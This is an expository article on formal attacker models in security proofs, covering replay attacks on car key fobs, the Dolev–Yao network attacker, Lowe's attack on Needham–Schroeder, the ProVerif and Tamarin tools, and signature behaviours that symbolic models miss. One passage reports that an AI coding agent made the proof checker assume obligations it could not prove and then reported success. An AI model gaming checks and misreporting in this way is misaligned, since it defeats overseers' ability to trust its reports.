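# Formal attacker models in security proofs and how realistic they are

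## What an attacker model is and what a security proof says

In computer security, a security proof is a mathematical argument that no attacker of a stated kind can break a given system. The attacker model specifies what an attacker can see, do, compute and corrupt, and what counts as a break. "Adversary" means the attacker in such a model. Researchers have used proofs in building secure systems for more than fifty years, chiefly for cryptographic protocols and critical software such as operating-system kernels, and software tools now check many of these proofs step by step. Attackers have still broken some of these systems. Some proofs contained mistakes, but other attacks succeeded despite a correct proof because they exploited a modelling gap, a difference between the model and the real system.

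The word "secure" adds to the confusion because it has several meanings. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, distinguish three: a system may withstand the attacks people actually make on it over some period, all possible attacks, or every attack feasible for attackers with specified powers of computation and observation. Non-experts who read that a system is "proved secure" tend to think it withstands all possible attacks, but a proof can show only that it withstands attacks feasible for the specified attackers.

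### Some cryptographic vocabulary

Encryption turns a message into a form that only the holder of a secret number, the key, can read. In the simplest case, both parties hold the same key. In public-key encryption, each party has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt messages to them, and a matching private key that only they can use to decrypt those messages. With a digital signature, the owner signs with the private key and anyone can check the signature with the public key. A hash function condenses data of any length into a short, fixed-length value, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same value.

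A protocol is a fixed exchange of messages by which parties authenticate each other (establish who they are dealing with) or agree on a key. Many protocols rely on nonces, which are random numbers used only once so that nobody can pass off an old message as a new one.

### The car key fob

Paulson's *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* gives the example of the first electronic car keys, which sent a fixed secret code. The car compared the code with its own copy before unlocking. A thief who recorded the signal could resend it at any time to open the car, which is called a replay attack. Encrypting the code would not have helped, because the thief could have replayed the encrypted version.

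One repair is for the fob to encrypt the current date and time, but then the fob needs an accurate clock. The other repair uses a nonce and three messages. The fob sends a request containing the car's identifier. The car picks a nonce *N*, encrypts it under a key *K* that it shares with the fob, and sends the result. The fob decrypts this and sends *N* back, and the car unlocks if the number matches.

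Whenever the car unlocks, its fob has answered the car's current challenge. The car generated *N* a moment ago, so no earlier recording contains it, except by a coincidence with odds below one in 10⁹⁶ if the nonce is 40 bytes long. *N* has left the car only in encrypted form, and only the car and the fob hold *K*, so whoever sends *N* back must have got it from the fob. The fob can have decrypted this challenge only after the car issued it.

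Thieves have since found other ways in. Paulson mentions attackers who load their own software into the car. In one such case, police arrested 31 people over equipment that its makers marketed as an "automotive diagnostic solution", according to The Record's *European gang that sold car hacking tools to thieves arrested*. The tool replaced the vehicles' original software so that the doors could be opened and the ignition started without the fob, according to a Europol statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Police breaks up criminal ring that hacked keyless systems to steal cars* (2022). Eurojust's *Criminals producing devices that unlock cars arrested in international operation* (2025) later announced five arrests over devices that bypassed cars' security systems and sold for between €3,000 and €50,000.

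None of this refutes the argument about the three messages, which applies only to a car whose lock follows the protocol. The lock stops following the protocol once the thief's software is running.

### The parts of an attacker model

The fob argument assumed that the thief can *observe* every radio message but cannot measure how long the fob takes to reply or how much power it draws. It also assumed that he can *send or change* messages, which includes copying, rerouting and deleting them and making up new ones. Paulson points out that nobody can prove a protocol ever finishes if the attacker can delete messages. A thief with a jammer can always keep the owner out of the car, so a proof can show at most that the car never opens wrongly.

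The model also specifies what the attacker can *compute*. In the model Paulson uses, the intruder can do essentially unlimited work but cannot guess a nonce or decrypt a message without the key. Other models replace those two prohibitions with a limit on the attacker's computing time. The model also specifies whom the attacker can *corrupt*. The thief in the fob example can corrupt nobody, since the fob and the car both stay honest and keep *K* secret. Models of computer networks allow more corruption. *Environmental Requirements for Authentication Protocols*, by Canetti, Meadows and Syverson, describes the standard intruder, who may cooperate with dishonest participants and may learn old session keys (the short-lived keys for a single conversation), though usually not the long-term keys that protect them.

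The last part of the model defines what counts as a *win*. Here the thief wins if the car unlocks although the fob has not answered the car's current challenge, which is the negation of the desired property. *Verification and Attack Synthesis for Network Protocols* (von Hippel, 2025) likewise defines the attacker's goal as the negation of the protocol's correctness property.

### The form of a security theorem

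With these parts in place, nearly every result in the field has the same shape. Let *C* be the class of attackers that the model allows, *M* a model of the system, and *P* the property that the system should keep. The theorem is then:

∀ *A* ∈ *C* : *M* ∥ *A* ⊨ *P*

In words, for every attacker *A* in *C*, the system model *M* running together with *A* keeps *P*.

A security proof is strong because it holds for every strategy the attacker model allows. A defender has to stop every strategy while an attacker needs to find only one that works, and the *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016) gives this asymmetry as the core reason why security needs formal methods. Testing covers only the attacks that somebody thought to try. The fob argument assumes nothing about the thief's plan, so it also covers plans that nobody has thought of yet, provided they use only the powers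 in the model. It covers every weaker thief too, which is why researchers like to prove security against attackers far more powerful than any they expect to meet.

The theorem also applies only within the limits set by *C* and *M*. Murray and van Oorschot argue that a proof establishes facts about a formal model, whereas the security of a deployed system is an empirical matter. Their example is row-hammer, an attack that changes the contents of computer memory without writing to the cells it changes. Proofs about software generally assume that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. If a row-hammer attack on verified software succeeds, the theorem is still true, but it has not protected the user. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) advises attackers to look first at the proof's hypotheses, including the unwritten ones, because any attack on a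 proved system has to contradict at least one of them.

Defenders can use the same advice, because a proof narrows down what they still have to check, though the checking is laborious. Murray and van Oorschot report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher on formal proof, needed about a week to understand the main theorem about one verified kernel well enough to lecture on it. They also sort assumptions by who can do something about them. A system's operator can enforce some, for instance by switching a feature off. Others concern the hardware, which the operator can only hope performs to specification. Assumptions about the attacker's abilities are also beyond the operator's control, and they create a moral hazard, because the easiest way to rescue a failing proof is to assume a weaker attacker.

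### Properties of one run and properties that compare runs

So far *P* has been a property of a single run. A complete record of one session between fob and car shows whether the car unlocked without an answer from the fob. "The key never appears on the network in readable form" is also a property of this kind, and a single bad run refutes it.

Secrecy often can't be judged from one run at a time. For example, a program might send the word "yes" if a secret bit is 1 and "no" if it is 0. The bit never crosses the network, and no single run looks wrong. The leak becomes visible only by comparing two runs that differ only in the secret, because the attacker receives a different word in each. Noninterference rules out such leaks by requiring that secret data have no effect on anything the attacker can observe. Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, classifies it as a hyperproperty, which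 is a property of sets of runs.

Such a property involves many pairs of runs, so the usual proof technique, called unwinding, reduces the work to single steps. The notation *s* ~ *t* means that the attacker cannot tell state *s* from state *t*. The proof uses two lemmas, each under suitable side conditions. The first says that if *s* ~ *t* and both take a step, the resulting states are again indistinguishable. The second says that a step that should be invisible to the attacker leads from a state to one that looks the same. Together, the lemmas show that if two runs of any length start in states that the attacker cannot tell apart, they also end in such states.

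Properties that compare runs are also easier to lose when a design is implemented. Suppose a specification lets a program send either 0 or 1. A program that always sends a secret bit meets the specification in every run, but it reveals the secret. This is one reason why, as Barthe notes, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code) can be correct in the usual sense without preserving security properties. What these properties guarantee also depends on what "observe" includes. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* says that the confidentiality result for seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, holds only for the channels visible in its hardware model, and acknowledges that the model does not capture every channel.

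### Five ways a proved system can fail

Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, summarizes a proof as a conditional: these properties hold in this model if these assumptions are met. Each part of the conditional can go wrong. Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, studied attacks on small processors with proved protections for sensitive programs and traced them to three root causes: mismatches between the implementation and the model, attacker capabilities missing from the model, and errors in deduction. Dividing the mismatches into two kinds and adding proofs about the wrong thing gives five causes.

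A *false assumption* is a hypothesis of the proof that does not hold in the real world. The fob argument needs nonces that nobody can guess. If the car has a poor random number generator, a thief who predicts *N* can send it without decrypting anything. Bugs in unverified helper code also count, because the proof of the main program assumes that the helpers work correctly. Such bugs are common. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reviews nine years of HACL*, a verified cryptographic library that Bhargavan helped to build, with about 135,000 lines of generated code. Most of the bugs that users found were in about 1,800 lines of unverified supporting code.

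A *missing behaviour* is something the real system does that the model cannot represent. For example, a car may accept new software, but the model of the three messages contains no software to replace.

A *missing power* is something the real attacker can do and the adversary cannot. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published some of the earliest protocols for distributing keys over a network. Canetti and colleagues point to two assumptions behind them: that old session keys would stay secret, and that participants would only try to talk securely to others they trusted. Later researchers dropped these assumptions, and each change revealed an attack. Paulson reports that Needham was annoyed. He had some reason to be, because the 1978 paper had stated its assumptions, and Paulson judges the protocol that assumed trusted partners correct by its own design criteria.

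It is not always clear whether a model is missing a behaviour of the system or a power of the attacker. For example, a secret leaks through timing only if the system takes longer for some secrets than for others and the attacker can measure the time, and a model may leave out either condition.

The proof may also establish the *wrong goal*. Suppose a fob answers challenges without anyone pressing a button. Two thieves could then relay the radio messages between a car in the street and a fob in the house. The fob has answered the current challenge, so the property holds, but the owner wanted the car to open only when the fob was beside it. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a case from practice, in which AI coding agents wrote security software along with its proofs. A checking tool confirmed all 49,280 proof obligations, the small logical claims to which it reduces a proof.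 Yet in the code for SSH, a protocol for remote login, an agent had swapped two fields in the formula that derives the session keys, and no obligation covered their order. The opening exchange also worked, and the mistake surfaced only when the first encrypted packet failed against an independent implementation.

Only the last way of failing, a *faulty proof*, is an error in the mathematics. *Provably insecure group authentication* (2020) examines a scheme that has a published security theorem but is open to a simple attack. The supposed proof tried to show that an adversary could not forge certain values, but the attack did not need to forge them. In effect, the proof assumed a particular kind of attack, so it did not cover every adversary in the model, which is what makes a security theorem valuable.

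Machine checking makes such slips rarer, but the checker can be bypassed. When one of Philipp's agents could not prove some obligations, it inserted commands that made the tool assume them, and then reported success. A human reviewer caught it. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen vulnerabilities that formal verification did not catch in two cryptographic libraries. Nine were in code that nobody had verified. The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs, where three specifications were wrong and one proof was false.

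## The Dolev–Yao attacker, who controls the network

The thief in the car-key example could read, change and invent radio messages but could not break the encryption. Dolev and Yao (1983) gave the first precise definition of such an attacker in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, and later researchers extended it to many more kinds of protocol. The Dolev–Yao attacker controls the whole network but cannot break cryptography. He belongs to the symbolic model, in which messages are abstract terms rather than strings of bits and cryptography follows only the rules that the model lists.

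### Three small protocols

Public-key encryption was still new when Dolev and Yao wrote. It worked well against an eavesdropper who only listens, but they worried about an "active" saboteur who also sends messages, and they thought informal arguments about such an attacker were too error-prone. Their introduction shows why with three small protocols in which *A* sends a secret *M* to *B*, and *B* replies by sending *M* back.

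In the simplest version of the protocol, *A* encrypts *M* with *B*'s public key, and *B* sends *M* back encrypted with *A*'s public key. The sender's name is sent unencrypted with the message. A saboteur *C* intercepts *A*'s message, replaces *A*'s name with his own and sends it on to *B*. *B* follows the protocol and returns *M* encrypted with *C*'s public key, so *C* can read it.

Putting the sender's name inside the encryption, next to *M*, stops this, and Dolev and Yao prove the improved version secure. They then add another layer of encryption. *A* encrypts *M* for *B*, appends *A*'s name, and encrypts the whole for *B* again, and *B* replies in the same format. *C* can break this version, although it looks safer. He takes *B*'s reply, which he cannot read, appends his own name, encrypts the result for *A* and sends it as if he were starting a conversation. *A* removes both layers of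 encryption, as the protocol requires, and sends the contents back encrypted for *C*. The contents include *M* under one remaining layer, which *C* removes by repeating the process. The extra layer makes the attack possible because *C* can attach his name to the encrypted *M*, whereas with a single layer he would have to read *M* before he could put his name next to it.

Dolev and Yao assume that nobody can break the encryption or tamper with the directory of public keys. Their saboteur can obtain every message on the network. He is also a legitimate user, so he can start a conversation with anyone, and anyone can start one with him.

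### The attacker's rules

The 1983 model had operations only for encrypting and decrypting messages and for adding, checking and removing names. Modern versions also let participants pair any two messages, and treat keys and nonces as terms like any other. *Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols*, by Cortier and Kremer, gives the standard rules. In the table below, ⟨*m*, *n*⟩ is the pair of *m* and *n*, {*m*}*k* is *m* encrypted under the key *k*, and pk(*X*) and sk(*X*) are the public and private keys of *X*.

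| If the attacker has | he can obtain | by |
|---|---|---|
| *m* and *n* | ⟨*m*, *n*⟩ | pairing |
| ⟨*m*, *n*⟩ | *m* and *n* | splitting |
| *m* and *k* | {*m*}*k* | encrypting with a shared key |
| {*m*}*k* and *k* | *m* | decrypting with a shared key |
| *m* and pk(*X*) | {*m*}pk(*X*) | encrypting with a public key |
| {*m*}pk(*X*) and sk(*X*) | *m* | decrypting with a private key |

Let *S* be the set of everything the attacker knew at the start or has seen since. The attacker's knowledge is the smallest set that contains *S* and is closed under the rules, meaning that anything the rules produce from its members is also a member. *S* ⊢ *m* means that *m* is in this set.

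Sundararajan's *Formal modeling of cryptographic protocols* describes the intruder as essentially the network itself. He adds every message that honest participants send to his knowledge *S*, and they receive messages only from him, so he must be able to derive each one from *S*. A protocol keeps a term *s* secret if *S* ⊢ *s* never becomes true in any run.

For a small example, which Cortier and Kremer also use, suppose the attacker has seen three messages: ⟨*k*₁, *k*₂⟩, ⟨*k*₃, *a*⟩ and {*n*}⟨*k*₁, *k*₃⟩. The last is a secret *n* encrypted under a key that consists of two parts. He obtains *n* in four steps:

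1. He splits ⟨*k*₁, *k*₂⟩ and gets *k*₁.
2. He splits ⟨*k*₃, *a*⟩ and gets *k*₃.
3. He pairs *k*₁ with *k*₃ and gets ⟨*k*₁, *k*₃⟩.
4. He uses this pair as the key to decrypt {*n*}⟨*k*₁, *k*₃⟩ and gets *n*.

To find this, a program has to build terms as well as take messages apart, because step 3 builds something. But a program that built terms freely would never stop, since the attacker can always pair a term with itself. Cortier and Kremer prove that any derivable term has a derivation that uses only pieces of the target and of the messages already in *S*. There are finitely many such pieces, so the program can keep adding those it can reach in one step until nothing new appears. It finishes in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

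The table has no rule for deriving *m* from {*m*}*k* without *k*, changing part of an encrypted message, or guessing a nonce. The assumption of perfect cryptography consists entirely of these omissions. Real ciphers, signatures and hash functions sometimes let an attacker do more than the rules permit.

### The Needham–Schroeder protocol and Lowe's attack

The best-known test of the model is a protocol that predates it. Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, wanted two parties to establish that each was really talking to the other. Their public-key protocol has seven messages, but four of them only fetch public keys from a server, and parties who already hold each other's keys can skip those. Three messages remain, with *Na* a nonce that *A* generates and *Nb* a nonce that *B* generates:

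| Message | Route | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *A* → *B* | {*Na*, *A*}pk(*B*) |
| 2 | *B* → *A* | {*Na*, *Nb*}pk(*A*) |
| 3 | *A* → *B* | {*Nb*}pk(*B*) |

This is the same reasoning as for the key fob, applied in both directions. Only *B* can decrypt message 1, so when *Na* comes back, *A* concludes that *B* is there. Only *A* can decrypt message 2, so when *Nb* comes back, *B* concludes that *A* is there. Only *A* and *B* should now know the two nonces.

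Needham and Schroeder ended their paper by warning that such protocols are prone to "extremely subtle errors" that normal operation is unlikely to reveal, and they called for techniques to verify the protocols. Seventeen years later, Lowe (1995) showed in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* that an intruder could pose as *A* to *B*. The intruder, *C*, is a network user with his own public key, and the attack begins when *A* opens an ordinary session with him. *C* then starts a second run with *B*. In the table, *C*(*A*) stands for *C* pretending to be *A*.

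| Step | Run | Route | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *A* with *C*, message 1 | *A* → *C* | {*Na*, *A*}pk(*C*) |
| 2 | "*A*" with *B*, message 1 | *C*(*A*) → *B* | {*Na*, *A*}pk(*B*) |
| 3 | "*A*" with *B*, message 2 | *B* → *C*(*A*) | {*Na*, *Nb*}pk(*A*) |
| 4 | *A* with *C*, message 2 | *C* → *A* | {*Na*, *Nb*}pk(*A*) |
| 5 | *A* with *C*, message 3 | *A* → *C* | {*Nb*}pk(*C*) |
| 6 | "*A*" with *B*, message 3 | *C*(*A*) → *B* | {*Nb*}pk(*B*) |

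In step 1 *C* receives a message meant for him, decrypts it and learns *Na*. In step 2 he encrypts the same contents for *B*. *C* cannot decrypt the reply in step 3, because *B* has encrypted it for *A*. But *A* is waiting for a reply from *C* that contains *Na* and a nonce *A* has not seen before, and *B*'s message has exactly that form, so *C* forwards it unchanged. *A* decrypts it, takes *Nb* for *C*'s nonce and returns it to *C* in step 5. *C* can now use *Nb* to finish the run with *B*, who believes that *A* has just set up a session.

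*C* used only the rules in the earlier table. He decrypted with his own key and encrypted with public keys. He could not read one of the messages, so he forwarded it to *A*, who decrypted it.

The damage depends on what the parties do next. Some researchers had suggested that the parties include the two nonces in later messages to prove their identity. Lowe supposes that *B* is a bank. *C* knows both nonces, so he can send *B* a message in *A*'s name asking it to transfer £1,000 from *A*'s account to his own.

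Lowe's repair adds *B*'s name to message 2, which becomes {*B*, *Na*, *Nb*}pk(*A*). *C* can still forward it to *A* in step 4, but *A* thinks the session is with *C* and stops on finding *B*'s name. *C* cannot change the name because he cannot decrypt the message. Dolev and Yao had made a similar change when they moved the sender's name inside the encryption. Lowe presents the repair as an instance of a design principle that Needham, one of the protocol's two designers, had published with Abadi in 1994. The principle is that a message should name any participant whose identity is essential to its meaning.

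Lowe's attack went unnoticed for so long partly because Dolev and Yao's algorithms could not take this protocol as input. Their saboteur was already a legitimate user in 1983, but their class of protocols had no nonces. The BAN logic, which Needham published with Burrows and Abadi in 1989, may be another reason. According to Paulson's *The Descent of BAN*, it set the research agenda for nearly a decade. The logic formalised the beliefs of honest participants and assumed that a protocol would not give secrets away, but in step 5 of Lowe's attack, *A* gives away *Nb*.

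### A dispute over assumptions

Paulson, who knew Needham, sets out the argument behind his annoyance at Lowe's attack. The 1978 paper assumed an intruder who could alter, copy, replay and invent messages on every communication path, but who had no identity as a participant. Needham and Schroeder offered their service to "principals that choose to communicate securely", each with a secure computer. Lowe's attack cannot start under those assumptions, because *A* never opens a session with a criminal.

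The protocol is secure against one class of attackers and insecure against a larger one, so there is no mathematical contradiction. In his essay on BAN, Paulson treats the case as a disagreement about working assumptions, since Lowe considered a misbehaving insider, while in the traditional model all criminals were outsiders. Anderson and Bond similarly say that a different weakness in the original Needham–Schroeder work, concerning old keys, was not necessarily an attack, because the inventors had claimed only to protect honest insiders from dishonest outsiders.

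Needham's defence is fair to the paper, but under the 1978 assumptions *B*'s guarantee depends on the honesty of everyone *A* might ever contact, and *B* cannot find out who they are. When *A* violates the assumption by talking to *C*, *C* deceives *B*. This dependence may have been tolerable when a network had few users and they knew one another. Cortier and Kremer accept that it is debatable whether Lowe's finding counts as an attack, but they argue that the old assumption no longer holds because computers run malware and phishing leads people to connect to malicious servers.

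Their example from practice resembles Lowe's. Google's single sign-on protocol let people identify themselves once and then use several services. In 2008, while building a formal model of the protocol, Armando and colleagues discovered that a dishonest service provider could impersonate any of its users at another provider. The users only had to log in to the dishonest service as normal. Google has since corrected the flaw. In Lowe's case, protecting against insiders also takes only one extra name in one message. A protocol must meet stricter requirements in models that let the attacker steal honest participants' keys.

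### What a computer can decide

Whether a protocol withstands the Dolev–Yao attacker is a mathematical question, and in 1983 it seemed that computers might be able to answer it. Dolev and Yao studied protocols in which each participant applies a fixed series of operations to the last message received and remembers nothing else. If the only operations are encryption and decryption, one can test such a protocol by eye. Every message must have at least one layer of encryption under the public key of one of the two participants, and anyone who uses their private key to prepare a reply must also use their own public key. The simplest of the three small protocols fails the second condition, because *B* decrypts with *B*'s private key and then encrypts only for *A*.

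Dolev and Yao also gave an algorithm for protocols that handle names as well, with a running time that grows at most with the eighth power of the protocol's length. The saboteur gains nothing by talking to anyone except *A* and *B*, so the algorithm can ignore all other users. Dolev, Even and Karp soon found a faster algorithm that takes time proportional to the cube of the length.

Small extensions can make the problem harder. Even and Goldreich (1983), in *On the Security of Multi-Party Ping-Pong Protocols*, kept the memoryless participants but allowed more than two of them. For any fixed number of parties, the problem can still be solved in polynomial time. If the number may vary between protocols, the problem is NP-hard, so probably no polynomial-time method exists. They also let participants operate on one half of a message alone. The problem then becomes undecidable, meaning that no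 algorithm can give the right answer for every such protocol.

Modern protocols join and split messages, so whether secrecy is decidable depends on what else is limited. Kuesters (2004) lists the parameters, the main ones being the number of sessions, the size of messages and the use of nonces. Secrecy is decidable when the number of sessions is fixed, but according to Cortier and Kremer, the tools can handle only two or three sessions in reasonable time. If they find no attack, there may still be one that needs more sessions.

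Secrecy is undecidable when the number of sessions is unlimited. Cortier and Kremer prove this by building a protocol around a puzzle called Post's correspondence problem. Given a list of pairs of words, the task is to choose pairs, with repetition allowed, so that the first words joined together spell the same string as the second words joined together. No algorithm can tell for every list whether this is possible. In the protocol, an honest participant accepts an encrypted pair of strings and returns a longer pair for each entry in the list, all encrypted under a key that the attacker lacks. The attacker chooses which of these to send back, so over many sessions he can assemble any sequence. With each pair the participant also sends a secret, encrypted so that the attacker can read it only if the two strings are equal. He can therefore learn the secret exactly when the puzzle has a solution,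 so a program that decided secrecy for all protocols could also tell whether a solution exists for every list.

This construction needs no nonces, only messages that can grow without limit. Limiting both message size and the number of nonces makes secrecy decidable again, but limiting message size alone does not.

### ProVerif and Tamarin

Undecidability rules out a program that always answers correctly. The two leading tools therefore sometimes give no answer or report an attack that does not exist.

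ProVerif, based on an algorithm Blanchet published in 2001, translates the attacker's rules and the protocol into statements of the form "if the attacker can have these messages, he can have that one". One such statement describes decryption. Another describes the second message of Needham–Schroeder: if the attacker can have {*Na*, *A*}pk(*B*), he can have {*Na*, *Nb*}pk(*A*). ProVerif then checks whether the statements together imply that he can have the secret. For the original protocol they do, and the derivation follows the steps of Lowe's attack.

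The translation simplifies the protocol in two ways. The attacker may use a statement any number of times and in any order, and two sessions with identical inputs get the same nonce instead of different ones. Both simplifications only help the attacker, so if ProVerif finds no derivation, the protocol is secure in the model for any number of sessions. If it finds one, the attack may be false. Cortier and Kremer give the example of a participant who hands out two encrypted nonces, offers to decrypt a single message of the attacker's choice, and reveals a secret to anyone who can show both nonces. The attacker can get only one nonce decrypted, so the secret is safe. But in the translation, the attacker can use the decryption statement twice and learn the secret. ProVerif can also run forever, but Cortier and Kremer report that false attacks and non-termination are rare on practical protocols,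 at least for simple secrecy.

Tamarin grew out of the work in *Automated Analysis of Diffie-Hellman Protocols and Advanced Security Properties* (Schmidt, Meier and colleagues, 2012). Tamarin describes a protocol as rules that turn one state of the system into another, so it can represent a step that happens only once. It starts from a violation of the desired property and works backwards through the steps that could have led to it. If every path ends in a contradiction, the property holds for any number of sessions. A path that can be completed into a run is an attack. The search may never end, in which case the user can guide it or prove intermediate results that cut off some paths.

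Basin and colleagues used automated tools in 2012 to find flaws in ISO/IEC 9798, an international standard for authentication, and the standard now includes their corrections. In *AutoTam*, Wilson, Asplund and Johansson (2026) list Tamarin analyses of TLS (which protects web traffic), the EMV standard for payment cards, and key agreement in 5G phone networks. They say that industry makes little use of these methods, partly because they require expertise. To keep the running program consistent with the model, they offer a language in which a developer writes the protocol once. Their software executes that description and also translates it into a Tamarin model. They prove that, given perfect cryptography, properties of individual runs established in the model also hold in the execution. They used the language to write a version of WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, that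 works with existing implementations.

### How realistic the network attacker is

Few real attackers can intercept every message between every pair of users. Needham and Schroeder conceded that this assumption might seem extreme, but called it the only safe one for designing authentication protocols. Assuming too strong an attacker does not weaken a successful proof, but it makes a failed proof harder to interpret, because the attack it reveals may require powers or luck that nobody has.

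Dolev and Yao recognised that some of their saboteur's moves work only if *A* starts a conversation at the right moment, which might never happen, so they called their definition of security conservative. They also analysed an "impatient saboteur", who starts conversations himself instead of waiting for others to contact him. Such a saboteur could not carry out Lowe's attack, which begins when *A* contacts *C*. An attacker can avoid waiting for that contact by using phishing to prompt it.

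Other published attacks are impossible for anybody to carry out. Paulson blames the security community's habit of rewarding new attacks, which gives people who build verification tools a reason to report them. Many real attacks splice pieces of old messages into a new one that looks right to its recipient. But some models ignore the difference between names, nonces and keys, so a tool using such a model may put two nonces into a field meant for one. In a real protocol these fields have fixed lengths, so two nonces cannot fit. Paulson once heard a student present an attack that put random junk into a timestamp field. The junk would have been the wrong length, and it would almost certainly have failed the recipient's check of the time too. Yet the attack had entered a database that researchers used to evaluate their tools. Reporting impossible attacks hurts the tools' reputation and also their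 users, because somebody has to check whether the real system would accept the messages in each attack.

That decision can be difficult even for experts. In *The Descent of BAN*, Paulson discusses a contract-signing protocol by Zhou and Gollmann in which a trusted third party keeps evidence for both sides. Gürgens and Rudolph found that Alice could cheat Bob by reusing an old session identifier after the third party had erased its records. A typical formal model would miss this attack because it would give the third party unlimited storage, while a more detailed model with limited storage would reveal it. Paulson adds that a real third party would probably keep a full archive, mostly offline. Whether the attack succeeded would then depend on how the third party settled disputes, which the protocol description did not cover.

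The model also leaves out ways of getting secrets that don't involve protocol messages. In 1997 Robert Morris, then chief scientist of the US National Security Agency, told Paulson never to forget "the three B's: Burglary, Bribery and Blackmail". Paulson regards them as irrelevant to cryptographic protocols. That is true of protocol design, but the insider assumption covers part of what Morris had in mind. If *C* bribes a third user, the model can treat that user as another dishonest participant, and a proof for *A* and *B* still holds. The proof is no longer useful if *C* bribes *A*, or breaks into *B*'s office and copies the private key.

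## Attacks that idealised cryptography leaves out

The Dolev–Yao attacker is weaker than a real one wherever real algorithms permit more than the model's rules do. Even algorithms that meet the standard definitions of security can behave in ways the rules leave out, and this harms some protocols but not others. Paulson justifies assuming perfect encryption and hashing by arguing that no protocol could be secure otherwise, which holds for algorithms that anyone can break but not for these.

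### Signatures that fit more than one key

For about twenty years, most symbolic tools described digital signatures with a single equation, which Jackson, Cremers and colleagues (2019), in *Seems Legit*, quote in this form:

verify(sign(*m*, *sk*), *m*, pk(*sk*)) = true

Here *sk* is a private key and pk(*sk*) is its public key. If someone signs *m* with *sk*, checking the signature against *m* and pk(*sk*) succeeds. No other equation contains "verify", so every other check fails. Each signature in the model therefore fits exactly one public key, although nobody stated this assumption.

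The standard definition of a secure signature scheme promises less. It requires that nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature on a new message, even after obtaining signatures on other messages of his choice. This protects keys that honest people generated, but it does not restrict keys that the attacker makes himself. Jackson and colleagues describe four behaviours that the definition permits and the equation rules out:

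| Behaviour | What the attacker can do | A scheme that allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Key substitution | Make a new key pair under which someone else's signature is valid | RSA-PSS |
| Malleability | Change a signature so that it stays valid for the same message and key | ECDSA |
| Re-signing | Turn a signature on a message he cannot read into his own signature on it | RSA-PSS |
| Colliding signatures | Make a key and a signature that is valid for several messages | Ed25519 |

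None of these is a programming error. They follow from the design of the schemes, all of which are in wide use.

To add key substitution to the model, Jackson and colleagues introduce a function, CEOgen, that takes a signature and returns a new private key. A second equation makes the signature valid under the matching public key:

verify(sign(*m*, *sk*), *m*, pk(CEOgen(sign(*m*, *sk*)))) = true

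They tried this on the Station-to-Station protocol, which builds on the Diffie–Hellman key exchange. *A* picks a secret number *x* and sends *g*ˣ, and *B* picks *y* and sends *g*ʸ. Both can then compute *g*ˣʸ, the session key, but an eavesdropper cannot feasibly do so. *A* and *B* each sign both values to show who they are. Each also attaches a certificate, in which an authority vouches that a public key belongs to a named person, and a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that only someone who knows *g*ˣʸ can compute.

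| Message | Route | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *A* → *B* | *g*ˣ |
| 2 | *B* → *A* | *g*ʸ, *B*'s certificate, *B*'s signature on *g*ˣ and *g*ʸ, MAC of that signature |
| 3 | *A* → *B* | *A*'s certificate, *A*'s signature on *g*ˣ and *g*ʸ, MAC of that signature |

With the old equation, Tamarin proves that whenever two honest parties share a key, they agree on each other's identity. With the second equation added, it finds an attack. The attacker, *E*, intercepts message 3 and computes a new key pair whose public key verifies *A*'s signature. *E* can get this public key certified because *E* holds the private key. *E* then replaces *A*'s certificate with the new one. The signature and its MAC are unchanged, so all of *B*'s checks succeed and *B* concludes that the session is with *E*.

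Only *A* and *B* ever learn the session key. The harm arises because *B* thinks it is writing to *E*, while *A* takes *B*'s messages as meant for *A*. If *B* were a bank and *A* used the session to deposit money, *B* would credit *E*.

Blake-Wilson and Menezes described this attack in 1999. Yet the 2012 paper from which Tamarin developed included proofs that two versions of Station-to-Station resist attacks of this kind. The proofs were correct for the old equation, but that equation cannot represent the attack.

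Repairing the protocol took several attempts. Blake-Wilson and Menezes suggested including both parties' names in the signed message, but in many schemes the attacker can choose a new message along with the new key, and so can change the names too. Of the six variants that Jackson and colleagues examined, only one kept all the desired properties with any signature scheme that meets the standard definition. It computes the session key from *g*ˣʸ and both parties' names, so parties who disagree about the names get different keys.

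Adding an equation for each known behaviour does not rule out others. Jackson and colleagues therefore built a second model with only three fixed rules. A genuine signature passes under an honestly generated key, a forged one fails under such a key, and repeating a check gives the same answer. In every other case the attacker decides whether the check succeeds. A proof in this model covers signature behaviours that nobody has discovered yet. However, an attack found in the model may be impossible in practice, because the attacker may have chosen an answer that no actual key produces. When this model yields an attack but none of the specific equations does, Jackson and colleagues advise treating the protocol as "Not Proven".

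### Three protocols with earlier proofs

Besides the textbook example of Station-to-Station, the same equations exposed flaws in protocols that people used or planned to use. WS-Security is a 2004 standard for protecting requests between web services. In one common configuration, the default in IBM's WebSphere, the client signs its request, and the server signs its response together with the client's signature. This was meant to tie each response to its request, and in 2006 a team at Microsoft Research used ProVerif to prove that it did.

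Jackson and colleagues found a new attack in which the attacker intercepts a request, computes a key pair that fits the client's signature, and replaces the client's certificate with his own. The server then encrypts its response for the attacker. If the request was a login, the response might contain the cookie that keeps the user logged in. Signing a signature does not necessarily bind the signer to the message or the key behind it, so the fix is to sign the original message and public key directly.

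DRKey lets the routers along a network path agree on keys with a packet's sender and receiver, who can then check which route the packet took. The protocol had a machine-checked proof from 2014. In the new attack, a malicious router takes a key that it cannot read, signed by an honest router, and re-signs it in an accomplice's name. The sender and receiver then believe they share this key with the accomplice. Packets can take a detour through the honest router without the sender or receiver noticing, and the accomplice could charge for carrying traffic that it never handled. The designers accepted that the attack was serious and changed the protocol.

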